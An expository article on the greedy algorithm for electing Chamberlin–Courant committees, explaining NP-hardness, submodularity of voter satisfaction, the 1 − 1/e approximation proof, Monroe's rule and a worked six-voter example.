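# The greedy algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant committee selection and its 1 − 1/e guarantee

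## The Chamberlin–Courant rule and the greedy algorithm

The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a committee of a fixed size. Each voter's representative is the committee member they like best, and the winning committee is the one that maximizes voters' total satisfaction with their representatives. Finding that committee exactly is computationally hard. The greedy algorithm is much simpler. It fills the seats one at a time, always picking the candidate who adds the most to total satisfaction. In every election, the resulting committee achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest possible total, where e ≈ 2.718.

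Chamberlin and Courant (1983) applied the mathematical study of voting to political representation in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*. They held that proportional representation matters for an assembly's debates as well as its votes, so each voter needs a representative who will speak roughly as the voter would. According to Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, most earlier work on proportional representation considered only first preferences, as party-list systems do. Chamberlin and Courant used the whole ranking. A voter represented by his or her second choice is slightly misrepresented, and one represented by the tenth choice is misrepresented a good deal more. The best assembly minimizes the total misrepresentation across all voters.

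### Ballots, representatives and satisfaction

An election consists of n voters, m candidates and a committee size k smaller than m. With ranked ballots, each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, and a scoring function assigns points to each position, using the same points for every voter. The most common choice is the Borda score, which gives m − r points to the candidate in position r. With four candidates, the positions are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Other scoring functions favor the top positions more steeply, but points are never negative and never increase down the ballot.

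With approval ballots, voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. An approved candidate gets 1 point and any other candidate gets 0. If every voter must approve exactly t candidates, this is called t-approval. It is also a scoring function, with 1 point for each of the top t positions and 0 for the rest.

Write s(v, c) for the points that voter v gives to candidate c, whatever the form of the ballot. The representative of v on a committee S is the member with the highest s(v, c), and the total satisfaction with S is

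f(S) = Σᵥ max { s(v, c) : c ∈ S }, with f(∅) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n voters. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a k-member committee with the largest f(S). Only the maximum counts, so a voter whose favourite already has a seat gains nothing from a second member whom he or she also likes. When k = 1 there is only one possible representative, and the rule elects the candidate with the highest total score. Under Borda scores that is the ordinary Borda rule, and Chamberlin and Courant presented their method as a variant of it.

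Many papers instead measure a committee's dissatisfaction, D(S), where lower is better. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, score a committee by the rank each voter gives their favourite member, averaged over voters, so a committee containing every voter's first choice scores 1. For Borda scores, f(S) = n(m − D(S)), so the same committee is best on both measures. However, a committee that is close to the best on satisfaction can be far from the best on dissatisfaction, because losing a few per cent of a large satisfaction total can double a small dissatisfaction.

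For approval ballots, f(S) is the number of voters who approve at least one member of S. If we treat each candidate as the set of voters who approve them, the task is to pick k sets whose union contains as many voters as possible. This is known in computer science as the maximum coverage problem. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, apply it to online deliberation. On the platform Polis, participants write short statements and mark which of the others' statements they agree with. The statements are the candidates, and the committee is a summary of the debate in which as many participants as possible find something they support.

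### Why the k most popular candidates can make a poor committee

The rule "elects the committee as a unit", as *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) puts it, rather than ranking the candidates by their individual scores and seating the top k. Suppose there are two seats, 60 voters approve x and y, and another 40 approve only z. Ranking by individual scores seats x and y, with 60 approvals each to z's 40. This committee satisfies only 60 voters, because everyone who approves y also approves x. The committee {x, z} satisfies all 100.

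Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Budgeted Social Choice*, showed that under Borda scoring, the k candidates with the highest total scores always achieve at least half of the optimal satisfaction, and sometimes hardly more. Each voter gives out 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 points, so the average candidate receives n(m − 1)/2 and the highest scorer at least that much. No committee can exceed n(m − 1), the total when every voter gets their first choice. The ratio can be close to half when k candidates sit just above the middle of every ballot and score slightly above average, while another k candidates share all the first places but rank low enough with the remaining voters to have lower total scores. Selecting the first group gives every voter a mediocre representative, although the second group would have given each voter their first choice.

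With other scores the loss can grow to a factor of k. With approval ballots, for example, suppose k near-identical candidates share the same N + 1 supporters, and k − 1 other candidates have N supporters each, with no overlap between the groups. The top k satisfy N + 1 voters, while one candidate from each group would satisfy kN + 1, and the ratio approaches k as N grows. The loss cannot exceed a factor of k, because a committee's total satisfaction is at most the sum of its members' individual scores. That sum is at most k times the score of the most popular candidate, who is always among the top k.

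A committee built for coverage can have members who represent very unequal numbers of people. In the example with 100 voters, x speaks for 60 and z for 40. Chamberlin and Courant wanted to correct for this by weighted voting, with each member casting as many votes in the assembly as he or she has voters, but x would then win every vote. Betzler and colleagues object more generally that proportional weights tend to give members with large constituencies too much power. The political scientist Burt Monroe, who proposed a related rule in 1995, insisted on one vote per member and therefore required each member to represent about n/k voters. None of this affects which committee the Chamberlin–Courant rule selects, and selecting that committee is the computationally hard part.

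### Why the best committee is hard to find

Evaluating one committee is quick, since finding each voter's highest score among the k members takes nk look-ups in all. But there are m!/(k!(m − k)!) possible committees, or about 17 trillion when choosing 10 candidates out of 100. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2013) uses Polish parliamentary elections as an example of scale, with 460 seats and roughly 6,000 candidates. The number of possible parliaments in that case has about 700 digits.

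If k is a small constant, exhaustive search is feasible in principle, because there are at most mᵏ committees, which is polynomial in m. Larger k requires a faster method, but there is strong reason to think that none works in general, because the problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm solved it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm for thousands of these problems, and almost all computer scientists believe that none exists for any NP-hard problem. The usual way to prove hardness is a reduction, which translates every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an election whose winning committee reveals the answer.

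For approval ballots, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2007), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, reduced a problem called exact cover by 3-sets to finding a best committee. Given n points, where n is divisible by three, and a list of triples of these points, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every point exactly once. Each point becomes a voter, and each triple becomes a candidate approved by exactly its three points. The committee has n/3 members. Since each member has three supporters, a committee can satisfy all n voters only if no two members share a supporter, in which case its triples form an exact cover. For example, with six points and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the committee of {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} satisfies every voter, while any committee containing {3, 4, 5} leaves at least one unsatisfied.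 A fast algorithm for finding best committees would therefore also solve exact cover quickly.

This argument does not work for Borda scores. It needs voters who are equally happy with several candidates and equally unhappy with all the rest, but a Borda ballot gives each candidate one point more than the next. Lu and Boutilier gave a separate proof that starts from the hitting set problem, which asks whether k elements can be chosen so that each of the given sets B₁, …, B_q contains at least one of them. Each element becomes a candidate and each set becomes a voter. Each voter ranks the members of their own set first, then a long block of filler candidates that belong to that voter alone, then all other candidates.

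The fillers reproduce the sharp drop between approval and disapproval. Let T be the sum of the sizes of all the sets, and give each voter T fillers. If k elements hit every set, then each voter's representative ranks no lower than the last member of that voter's set, and total satisfaction is at least qm − T. Conversely, in any committee that reaches this total, no voter's representative can come from below the filler block, because that voter alone would lose more than T points. Every representative therefore comes from the voter's own set or the voter's own fillers. Each such filler represents only one voter, so it can be replaced with a member of that voter's set without lowering anyone's satisfaction. After all the replacements, the committee hits every set. So some committee reaches qm − T exactly when k elements can hit every set.

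This hardness concerns the worst case, and some elections are easy. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on an axis, such as left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less as they get further from the voter's ideal point in either direction. For such preferences, Betzler and colleagues gave an exact algorithm that takes on the order of nm² steps. Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) reduced this to almost linear time in the size of the input in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*. Keeping the committee small helps less. Betzler and colleagues also showed that the problem is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter, for both approval and Borda scores. It is therefore very unlikely that any algorithm has a running time bounded by a function of k alone multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the size of the input.

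Integer programming is the standard exact method for general preferences. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each candidate, recording whether the candidate is elected, and one for each voter and candidate pair, recording whether that candidate represents that voter. A solver looks for the best consistent setting of these variables. This works for elections of moderate size, but Procaccia and colleagues object that the programs become enormous when there are many candidates, and that solving integer programs is itself NP-complete.

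### The greedy algorithm

If an optimal committee is too hard to compute, we can look for an algorithm that always returns a committee with close to optimal satisfaction. An algorithm has approximation ratio r, for some r between 0 and 1, if in every election it returns a committee whose satisfaction is at least r times the optimum. A single election where the algorithm does poorly therefore limits its ratio. The ratio does not guarantee which candidates win, since two committees with nearly the same satisfaction may have no members in common.

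Lu and Boutilier were the first to prove such a ratio for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, as Skowron and colleagues note. They were interested in recommendation more than parliamentary elections. A website that knows its visitors can show each of them something different, unless it has too little data about individuals or privacy rules forbid using it. Other limits are physical or financial. A shop has limited shelf space, a factory can make only a few versions of a product, and a city builds a few bus routes for everyone. In Lu and Boutilier's example, a video store can afford four of the month's new releases and wants to make its customers as happy as possible, given that each will rent the available film they like best. The problem ranges from an ordinary vote, when the store can buy only one film, to full personalisation, when its budget is unlimited, and the interesting cases lie in between.

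In Lu and Boutilier's general model, each item has a fixed cost and a further cost for each person who uses it, as with dishes at a banquet. The goal is to assign people to items so that the total score is as high as possible within a budget. When all items have the same fixed cost and usage is free, the budget just limits the number of items. They call this special case the limited choice model, and it is the same problem as electing a Chamberlin–Courant committee. They proposed the following procedure for it, which works for every scoring function and for approval ballots.

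1. Start with the empty committee S and record a current satisfaction of 0 for every voter.
2. For each candidate c outside S, compute the marginal gain f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S). A voter contributes the difference between s(v, c) and his or her current satisfaction if c is an improvement, and nothing otherwise.
3. Add the candidate with the largest marginal gain to S, settling ties in any way, and update the satisfaction of the voters who prefer the new member.
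4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S has k members.

Each round goes through at most m candidates and n voters, so k rounds take on the order of nmk steps. To fill 10 seats from 100 candidates, the algorithm computes 955 marginal gains, whereas an exhaustive search would have to compare 17 trillion committees. With approval ballots, a candidate's marginal gain is the number of their supporters who do not yet have a representative. In the election with 60 and 40 voters, the greedy algorithm therefore first seats either x or y, who are tied. The other majority candidate then adds nothing, so the remaining seat goes to z.

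The 1 − 1/e guarantee follows from a general 1978 theorem by George Nemhauser and colleagues. The theorem applies because f is monotone, meaning that adding a candidate never lowers f, and submodular, meaning that a candidate's marginal gain never grows as the committee grows.

The same function appears in the planning literature. There, the candidates are possible sites for warehouses or clinics, the voters are customers, and s(v, c) is the value of site c to customer v. Then f(S) is the total value of opening the sites in S when every customer uses the site that is best for them. Planners more often minimise the total distance from customers to their nearest open site, which is called the k-median problem. Procaccia and colleagues point out that this problem matches the Chamberlin–Courant rule with misrepresentation in place of distance. But voters' rankings need not behave like distances,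 so algorithms that depend on geometry do not automatically carry over to voting.

### An election with six voters

The greedy algorithm can miss the optimum, as in this small election with four candidates and two seats. Three voters rank the candidates a, c, d, b, and the other three rank them b, c, d, a, so c is everyone's second choice. The Borda points are as follows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
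| Each of the three voters with a on top | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each of the three voters with b on top | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total from all six voters | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

When the committee is empty, a candidate's marginal gain is their total score. Under Borda scores, the greedy algorithm therefore always picks the Borda winner first, as *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (2019) notes. Here that is c, with 12 points, which gives all six voters a satisfaction of 2. Adding a would raise three of them to 3, a gain of 3 points, and adding b would do the same for the other three. Adding d would gain nothing, since every voter prefers c to d. If the tie is broken in favor of a, the algorithm ends with {a, c} and a total of 15.

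The best committee is {a, b}, which gives every voter their first choice and scores 18. Of the other pairs, {b, c} also scores 15, and the three containing d score 12 each. Greedy thus reaches 15/18, or about 83%, of the optimum.

The greedy algorithm first picks c, which is the best committee of one, but the best committee of two does not contain c. Replacing c with b at the end would raise the total from 15 to 18, which the algorithm cannot do because it only adds members.

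The outcome also depends on the scoring function. If the same six people approve only their top candidate, a and b have three supporters each and c has none, so greedy picks a and b, which is optimal. If they approve their top two, c alone satisfies all six, and a second member adds nothing. Choosing the compromise candidate first can make greedy suboptimal only when a second choice scores lower than a first.

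The relative gap is larger when measured by dissatisfaction than the one-sixth shortfall in satisfaction. The average rank of a representative is 1 for {a, b} and 1.5 for {a, c}, so the dissatisfaction of {a, c} is 50% higher than the optimum.

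## Why voter satisfaction is a submodular function

In the six-voter election, c adds 12 points to an empty committee, 6 points to {a} and nothing to {a, b}. In any election, the points a candidate adds never increase as the committee grows.

### Two forms of the definition

Let f be any function that gives a number to each set of candidates, including the empty set and sets with more than k members. It is monotone if f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever T contains every member of S, written S ⊆ T. In other words, no marginal gain is negative. The function is submodular if, whenever S ⊆ T and c is outside T,

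f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {c}) − f(T).

So candidate c adds at least as much to the smaller committee as to the larger one. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) illustrates this with breakfast drinks. Tea is worth less to someone who already has coffee, because either drink will wake them up. Milk is worth more to someone who has coffee, and a function that gave milk this extra value would not be submodular. Under a submodular function, candidates can be substitutes, like tea and coffee, but never complements, like milk and coffee.

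Many texts start from a different inequality, which must hold for every pair of sets A and B:

f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B).

The two definitions are equivalent. To get the first from the second, take A = S ∪ {c} and B = T. Since c is outside T, the union is T ∪ {c} and the intersection is S, so f(S ∪ {c}) + f(T) ≥ f(T ∪ {c}) + f(S). Rearranging gives the inequality for marginal gains.

For the other direction, let c₁, …, cᵣ be the candidates in A but not in B. We add them in order to two committees, one starting as A ∩ B and the other as B. The first committee is always contained in the second, so each new candidate raises f at least as much for the first as for the second. At the end, the first committee is A and the second is A ∪ B. Summing the gains gives f(A) − f(A ∩ B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) − f(B), which is the second definition rearranged.

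A quicker test for submodularity, which Faenza sets as an exercise in *Submodular functions*, is to check only that c's marginal gain never rises when one other candidate joins the committee. This is enough because any committee T that contains S can be built from S by adding one candidate at a time, and if c's gain does not rise at any step, it does not rise overall.

If the inequality is always an equality, the function is called modular. An example is the sum of the members' individual scores, where a candidate adds the same amount whoever else is on the committee. The greedy algorithm then picks the k highest scorers, which is optimal. The Chamberlin–Courant objective is harder to maximize because a candidate's gain depends on who is already on the committee.

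### The proof

Start with a single voter v. Write u(S) for the highest score that v gives to any member of S, with u(∅) = 0. When c joins S, either v prefers c to the current representative and gains the difference, or nothing changes for v. The voter's gain is therefore

max(0, s(v, c) − u(S)).

This gain is never negative, so u is monotone. If S ⊆ T, then v's best score in T is at least as high as in S, so u(S) ≤ u(T). This also holds when S is empty, because scores are never negative. It follows that s(v, c) − u(T) ≤ s(v, c) − u(S), so v gains at least as much when c joins S as when c joins T, which means u is submodular.

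Total satisfaction f is the sum of these functions over all n voters. Adding the n voters' inequalities for monotonicity, and likewise for submodularity, shows that f has both properties. The argument still works if we multiply each voter's function by a non-negative weight, such as the number of people who cast the same ballot.

The table follows candidate c in the six-voter election as the committee grows. Three voters rank the candidates a, c, d, b, and the other three rank them b, c, d, a.

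| Committee before c joins | Current score, each voter with a on top | Current score, each voter with b on top | Marginal gain of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| {d} | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| {a, d} | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {a, b, d} | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The same example illustrates the other definition, f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B). The committees A = {a, d} and B = {c, d} each score 12, their union {a, c, d} scores 15, and their intersection {d} scores 6. The inequality holds because 12 + 12 = 24 is at least 15 + 6 = 21. The difference of 3 equals the drop in c's gain, which is 6 when c joins {d} and 3 when c joins {a, d}.

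Submodularity applies only to pairs of committees where one contains the other. Candidate a adds 3 points to {c} but 6 points to the larger committee {b, d}, which is consistent with submodularity because {b, d} does not contain c. Candidate a adds less to {c} because the three voters who rank a first already get 2 points each from c, but only 1 each from d.

### Every scoring election as a coverage problem

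With approval ballots, satisfaction is submodular because the number of a candidate's supporters without a representative cannot increase as the committee grows. Bilmes shows how to write any best-representative function in the same form, using one yes-or-no term for each score level.

Under Borda scores, a representative worth 2 points to a voter meets two thresholds, "at least 1 point" and "at least 2 points". We can replace each voter with m − 1 approval voters, where the j-th approves every candidate worth at least j points to the original voter. A voter with the ranking a, c, d, b becomes three voters who approve {a, c, d}, {a, c} and {a}. The six original voters become 18 approval voters, of whom the committee {a, c} covers 15 and {a, b} covers all 18, matching the Borda totals. For other scores, each threshold gets a weight equal to the gap between its score and the next lower one.

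Any approximation ratio that holds for maximum coverage with weighted voters also holds for every scoring function. The reverse is not true, because Borda ballots produce only coverage problems in which each original voter's approval sets are nested and grow by one candidate at a time. An algorithm may therefore do better on Borda elections than on coverage problems in general.

### What the proof requires

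The proof assumes only that the scores s(v, c) are non-negative and that each voter's satisfaction is the score of their highest-scoring committee member. Voters can therefore use different scoring functions, rate candidates on a scale instead of ranking them, give several candidates the same score, or leave some unranked (as long as these count as 0). For example, f is still submodular if one voter gives three candidates 10, 9 and 0 points while another gives them 1, 1 and 0, although the first voter would then have much more influence on the result, which may be unfair.

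Alexanderian's *A brief note on approximate optimization of submodular functions* presents this general version for the site-planning problem, with an arbitrary table of real numbers. Alexanderian requires non-negative entries only for monotonicity, but submodularity also requires them if f(∅) = 0. Suppose a single voter gives x a score of −5 and y a score of −10. Adding x to the empty committee changes the total from 0 to −5, a marginal gain of −5, while adding x to {y} changes it from −10 to −5, a marginal gain of 5. Adding 10 to both scores would restore submodularity, but it would also change the ratios between committees' totals, so 63% of the best shifted total does not correspond to 63% of the best original total.

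The argument also depends on measuring a voter's satisfaction by their best committee member alone. If satisfaction were the average score of all members, adding someone the voter dislikes would lower it, and f would not be monotone. Rules that count several of a voter's favourite members need a separate argument.

With Borda scores, dissatisfaction is supermodular, because D(S) = m − f(S)/n for any non-empty committee S and the minus sign reverses the inequality. In the six-voter election, adding c to {d} lowers the average rank from 3 to 2, while adding c to {a, d} lowers it only from 2 to 1.5. The greedy algorithm picks the same candidates whether it maximizes f or minimizes D.

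### The worst-off voter

The version of the rule that Skowron and colleagues call egalitarian maximizes the lowest satisfaction of any voter instead of the total. This objective is monotone but not submodular. Suppose there are two voters, one approving only x and the other only y. Adding y to the empty committee leaves the minimum at 0, because the first voter approves no one on it. Adding y to {x} raises the minimum from 0 to 1. The two candidates are complements here, because neither raises the minimum without the other.

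The greedy algorithm can then fail badly. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, gives an example that is easy to adapt to voting. Two voters score three candidates for two seats as follows.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Second voter | 0 | 100 | 1 |

If we use the greedy algorithm to maximize the lower of the two satisfactions, it picks z first, because x or y alone would leave one voter with 0. Whichever candidate it picks second, one voter still has only 1 point, whereas the committee {x, y} would give each voter 100. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the ratio of the greedy result to the best possible result as small as we like. If we maximize total satisfaction instead, the greedy algorithm picks x and y.

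No other efficient algorithm can solve this problem in general, unless P = NP. With approval ballots, the worst-off voter has 1 point if every voter has a representative and 0 otherwise. An algorithm with any positive approximation ratio would therefore have to find a committee that represents every voter whenever one exists, so it could solve the exact cover problem from the hardness proof for approval ballots. For Borda scores, Skowron and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant ratio for the worst-off voter, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[2] are equal, which most researchers believe is false.

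Submodularity can still help if the committee is allowed to be larger. Krause and colleagues cap satisfaction at a target level, which in voting terms means lowering every score above the target to the target. Total satisfaction under these capped scores is still a best-representative function, so the proof above applies to it. It reaches n times the target exactly when every voter has reached the target. The greedy algorithm adds members until this happens, and a binary search finds a suitable target.

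When scores are whole numbers, the resulting committee serves its worst-off voter at least as well as any committee of k members would serve its own. It has at most k(1 + log B) members, where B is the highest total score of any single candidate. Krause and colleagues also show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller committee.

### Monroe's rule

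Monroe's rule also maximizes total satisfaction, but each member must represent about the same number of voters. *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (2013) defines this as between n/k rounded down and n/k rounded up.

Suppose for simplicity that k divides n. For a partial committee S, let M(S) be the highest total satisfaction we can reach by assigning at most n/k voters to each member of S, with unassigned voters counting as 0. In the six-voter election with two seats, each member can represent up to three voters. Candidate c alone now scores 6 instead of 12, while a and b alone score 9 each. The greedy algorithm therefore starts with a or b, adds the other, and reaches the optimal score of 18. The gains from adding c to the four committees in the earlier table are now 6, 6, 3 and 0, so they again never increase.

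The one-voter proof no longer works, because voters now compete for representatives. Suppose each member can represent only one voter. The first voter gives x 4 points and y 3, and the second gives x 3 points and y 0. If x is the only member, the best assignment gives x to the first voter, for a total of 4. When y joins, the best assignment gives y to the first voter and x to the second, which raises the total to 6 but lowers the first voter's satisfaction from 4 to 3. Individual voters' satisfaction is therefore not even monotone, so the proof must consider the whole assignment at once.

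Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice*, proved that M is nevertheless submodular. Their proof treats a committee as a supply of places. Each member offers n/k places, each place can serve one voter, and candidates outside the committee offer none. They prove a more general result, in which candidates can offer any number of places. Let p and q be two such supplies, where every candidate offers at least as many places in q as in p. Then giving candidate c one more place raises the maximum total satisfaction at least as much under p as under q.

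We prove the claim by induction on the number of voters. It is trivial when there are none. Let Z(p) be the best total under supply p, and let Z′(p) be the best total under p without a fixed voter i. We write p + c for p with one more place at c, and p − x for p with one fewer place at x.

1. Take a best assignment under q + c. If nobody has a place with c, the extra place gained nothing under q, and the claim holds. Otherwise let i be a voter whom c represents. The remaining voters share the supply q, so Z(q + c) = s(i, c) + Z′(q).
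2. We can also give voter i the extra place under p, so Z(p + c) ≥ s(i, c) + Z′(p).
3. Let x be voter i's representative in a best assignment under p. Then Z(p) = s(i, x) + Z′(p − x). Since x offers at least as many places in q, we could assign i to x there too, so Z(q) ≥ s(i, x) + Z′(q − x).
4. Subtracting, the gain from the extra place under p is at least s(i, c) − s(i, x) + [Z′(p) − Z′(p − x)]. The gain under q is at most s(i, c) − s(i, x) + [Z′(q) − Z′(q − x)].
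5. Each bracket is the value of one extra place with x for the voters other than i. By the induction hypothesis, the bracket for p is at least as large as the bracket for q, which proves the claim.

If voter i has no representative under p, the gain under p is at least s(i, c) and the gain under q is at most s(i, c), so the claim still holds. Adding c to a committee means adding n/k places one at a time. Applying the claim to each place and summing the gains shows that M is submodular. Like the simpler proof for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, this one assumes only that scores are non-negative.

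In the full version of the proof, Skowron and colleagues assume that k divides n. Without this assumption, limiting the number of voters each member can represent does not guarantee Monroe's minimum. With four voters and three seats, for example, Monroe's rule requires groups of two, one and one, but a limit of two voters per member would also allow two members to represent two voters each and the third to represent none.

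Submodularity gives the greedy algorithm the same 1 − 1/e guarantee for Monroe's rule, and this was the first approximation result for the rule that covered all scoring functions. The computation is much slower than under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, where a marginal gain requires one comparison per voter, because the algorithm has to solve a network flow problem to find a new best assignment for every candidate it considers.

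*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes the approval-ballot version of Greedy Monroe, a faster method that assigns a group of voters to each new member and never reassigns them. The submodularity of M alone does not give a guarantee for this method, because M is calculated using the best possible assignment after every addition.

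## How submodularity gives the 1 − 1/e guarantee

Let O be a best committee with k members, and write OPT for its satisfaction f(O). Let Sᵢ be the greedy committee after i rounds, so S₀ is empty. If f is monotone and submodular and f(∅) = 0, then

f(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) · OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) · OPT.

The proof compares the greedy committee with O, although nobody running the algorithm knows what O is.

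### Each round closes at least 1/k of the gap

Suppose the algorithm has chosen a partial committee S. Call OPT − f(S) the gap, and let g be the largest marginal gain any candidate offers, which is the amount the next round adds to f(S). Let o₁, …, oₖ be the members of O.

1. **Monotonicity:** OPT ≤ f(S ∪ O), because adding the members of S to O cannot lower satisfaction.
2. **Arithmetic:** f(S ∪ O) equals f(S) plus the gains from adding o₁, …, oₖ to S one after another.
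3. **Submodularity:** when oⱼ joins, the committee already contains S and perhaps other members of O, so oⱼ adds at most as much as it would add to S alone.
4. **The greedy choice:** no candidate adds more than g to S. Members of O who are already in S add nothing.

Together these give OPT ≤ f(S) + k · g, so g is at least 1/k of the gap.

The committee S ∪ O can have up to 2k members, so it is usually too large to elect. The proof uses it only to show that the members of O could jointly close the whole gap, which means that one of them could close at least 1/k of it alone. This step from the joint gain to a single member's gain fails for complements, such as x and y in the example of the worst-off voter.

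Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. The gap starts at OPT, because f(∅) = 0, so after k rounds it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) for every x, setting x = 1/k and raising both sides to the power k gives (1 − 1/k)ᵏ ≤ 1/e. Alexanderian notes that the argument does not depend on how ties are broken.

In the six-voter election, k = 2 and OPT = 18, so each round must close at least half of the gap.

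| Round | Gap before | Least the round must close | What it closes | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: c joins | 18 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 2: a joins | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first round, only line 4 of the proof is a strict inequality, because a and b, the members of the best committee, each add 9 points to the empty committee, while c adds 12. In the second round, every line holds with equality. The committee {a, b, c} scores 18, a and b each add 3 points to {c} whichever is added first, and no candidate adds more. The final gap is 3, which is below the 4.5 that the theorem allows.

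### The ratio for a given number of seats

The guarantee is better for small committees.

| k | Share of OPT that greedy always reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.651 |
| Limit as k grows | 0.632 |

With one seat, greedy picks the best candidate. With two seats, it always achieves at least three quarters of the optimum. The guaranteed fraction then falls slowly as seats are added, and for a parliament of 460 it is 0.6325, almost at the limit of 1 − 1/e. For each number of seats k, there are elections in which greedy does no better than the guarantee for that k, although not under Borda scores, where a stronger bound holds.

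The guarantee can also improve when the committee contains more than half of the candidates. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, proved better guarantees for cases where the greedy and optimal solutions overlap. Any two committees of k members chosen from m candidates share at least 2k − m members, so they must overlap when k > m/2.

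The guarantee also applies to every smaller committee formed during the run. The first five members that greedy elects achieve at least 67.2% of the highest satisfaction possible with five members, and the first ten achieve at least 65.1% of the highest possible with ten. An organizer who has not settled the number of seats can therefore run the algorithm once and shorten the list later, even though the optimal committees of five and ten may have no members in common.

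### From bank accounts to elections

The guarantee is older than the voting rule. In *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float*, Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser (1977) asked where a company should keep its bank accounts if it pays clients in many cities by check. The company has the use of its money until a check clears, which takes a time that depends on the bank's city and the city where the client cashes the check. The company therefore wants to pay each client from whichever of its accounts clears most slowly. If clients are voters, bank cities are candidates and clearing times are scores, choosing at most K accounts is the same problem as electing a Chamberlin–Courant committee of K members.

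Cornuejols and colleagues showed that the greedy algorithm never loses more than a fraction ((K − 1)/K)ᴷ of the optimum, which is the bound proved above, and that some instances reach this bound. Two other methods they studied can lose at least (K − 1)/(2K − 1), which is close to half when K is large. During the deliberations for the 1977 Lanchester Prize, Alan Goldman found an error in their published proof of one lemma. They replied in a note, *On "Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float"*, that the lemma was true and pointed readers to their original proof, which was correct "but long and intricate".

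In 1978 Nemhauser and Fisher, working with Laurence Wolsey, extended the bound to all monotone submodular functions. Alexanderian credits them with the idea behind the short proof above. Chamberlin and Courant published their rule in 1983, and Lu and Boutilier applied the theorem to elections in 2011.

Goundan and Schulz, in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, quote a lemma from the 1978 work that shows how closely the proof fits its assumptions. A function f is monotone and submodular exactly when, for all committees S and T,

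f(T) ≤ f(S) + the sum, over the members c of T outside S, of f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S).

Lines 1 to 3 of the proof establish this inequality for monotone submodular functions. Conversely, any function that satisfies it for all S and T is monotone and submodular. If T is inside S, the sum is empty and the inequality becomes f(T) ≤ f(S), which is monotonicity. If T = S ∪ {c, d}, rearranging shows that c adds no more to S ∪ {d} than to S, which is the quick test for submodularity. The guarantee uses the inequality only when T is the optimal committee and S is one of the greedy committees, so greedy can also do well on some functions that violate it for other choices of S and T.

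### An upper bound on the optimum from the same run

The theorem covers the worst election, and most elections are easier. The same inequality shows how well greedy has done in a particular one. For any committee S,

OPT ≤ f(S) + the sum of the k largest marginal gains at S.

The algorithm already computes all of these gains to find the largest, so each round gives an upper bound on OPT with almost no extra computation. Computing the gains once more after the last seat is filled gives another bound. The smallest of these bounds is the tightest.

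For the six-voter election, the bounds are as follows.

| Committee S | f(S) | Two largest gains | Upper bound on OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 12 and 9 | 21 |
| {c} | 12 | 3 and 3 | 18 |
| {a, c} | 15 | 3 and 0 | 18 |

Greedy scores 15, so it reaches at least 15/18, or 83%, of the optimum, and we know this without finding the best committee. The same bound shows that greedy is optimal in the earlier approval election, where 60 voters approve x and y and 40 approve z. After greedy seats x, the remaining gains are 40 for z and 0 for y, so OPT is at most 100, which is greedy's score.

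This check never gives a worse figure than the theorem. Let U be the smallest of the upper bounds from the k rounds. In every round, U − f(S) is at most k times the gain from greedy's next addition, so the earlier calculation works with U in place of OPT and gives f(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ)U. Since f(Sₖ) cannot exceed OPT, U is never more than about 1.58 times OPT. Cornuejols and colleagues proved the same worst-case error for an upper bound computed from a Lagrangian dual.

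If greedy reaches only 70% of U, its committee may be poor, or it may be close to optimal, with U well above the optimal score.

### Electing more than k candidates

The argument does not have to stop after k rounds. Suppose greedy elects l candidates and we still compare them with the best committee of k. Each round closes at least 1/k of the gap, so

f(Sₗ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ˡ) · OPT ≥ (1 − e^(−l/k)) · OPT.

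If the greedy algorithm selects 2k members, it guarantees 86% of the satisfaction of the best k-member committee. The guarantee rises to 95% with 3k members and 99.3% with 5k. Stopping after k/2 rounds guarantees 39%.

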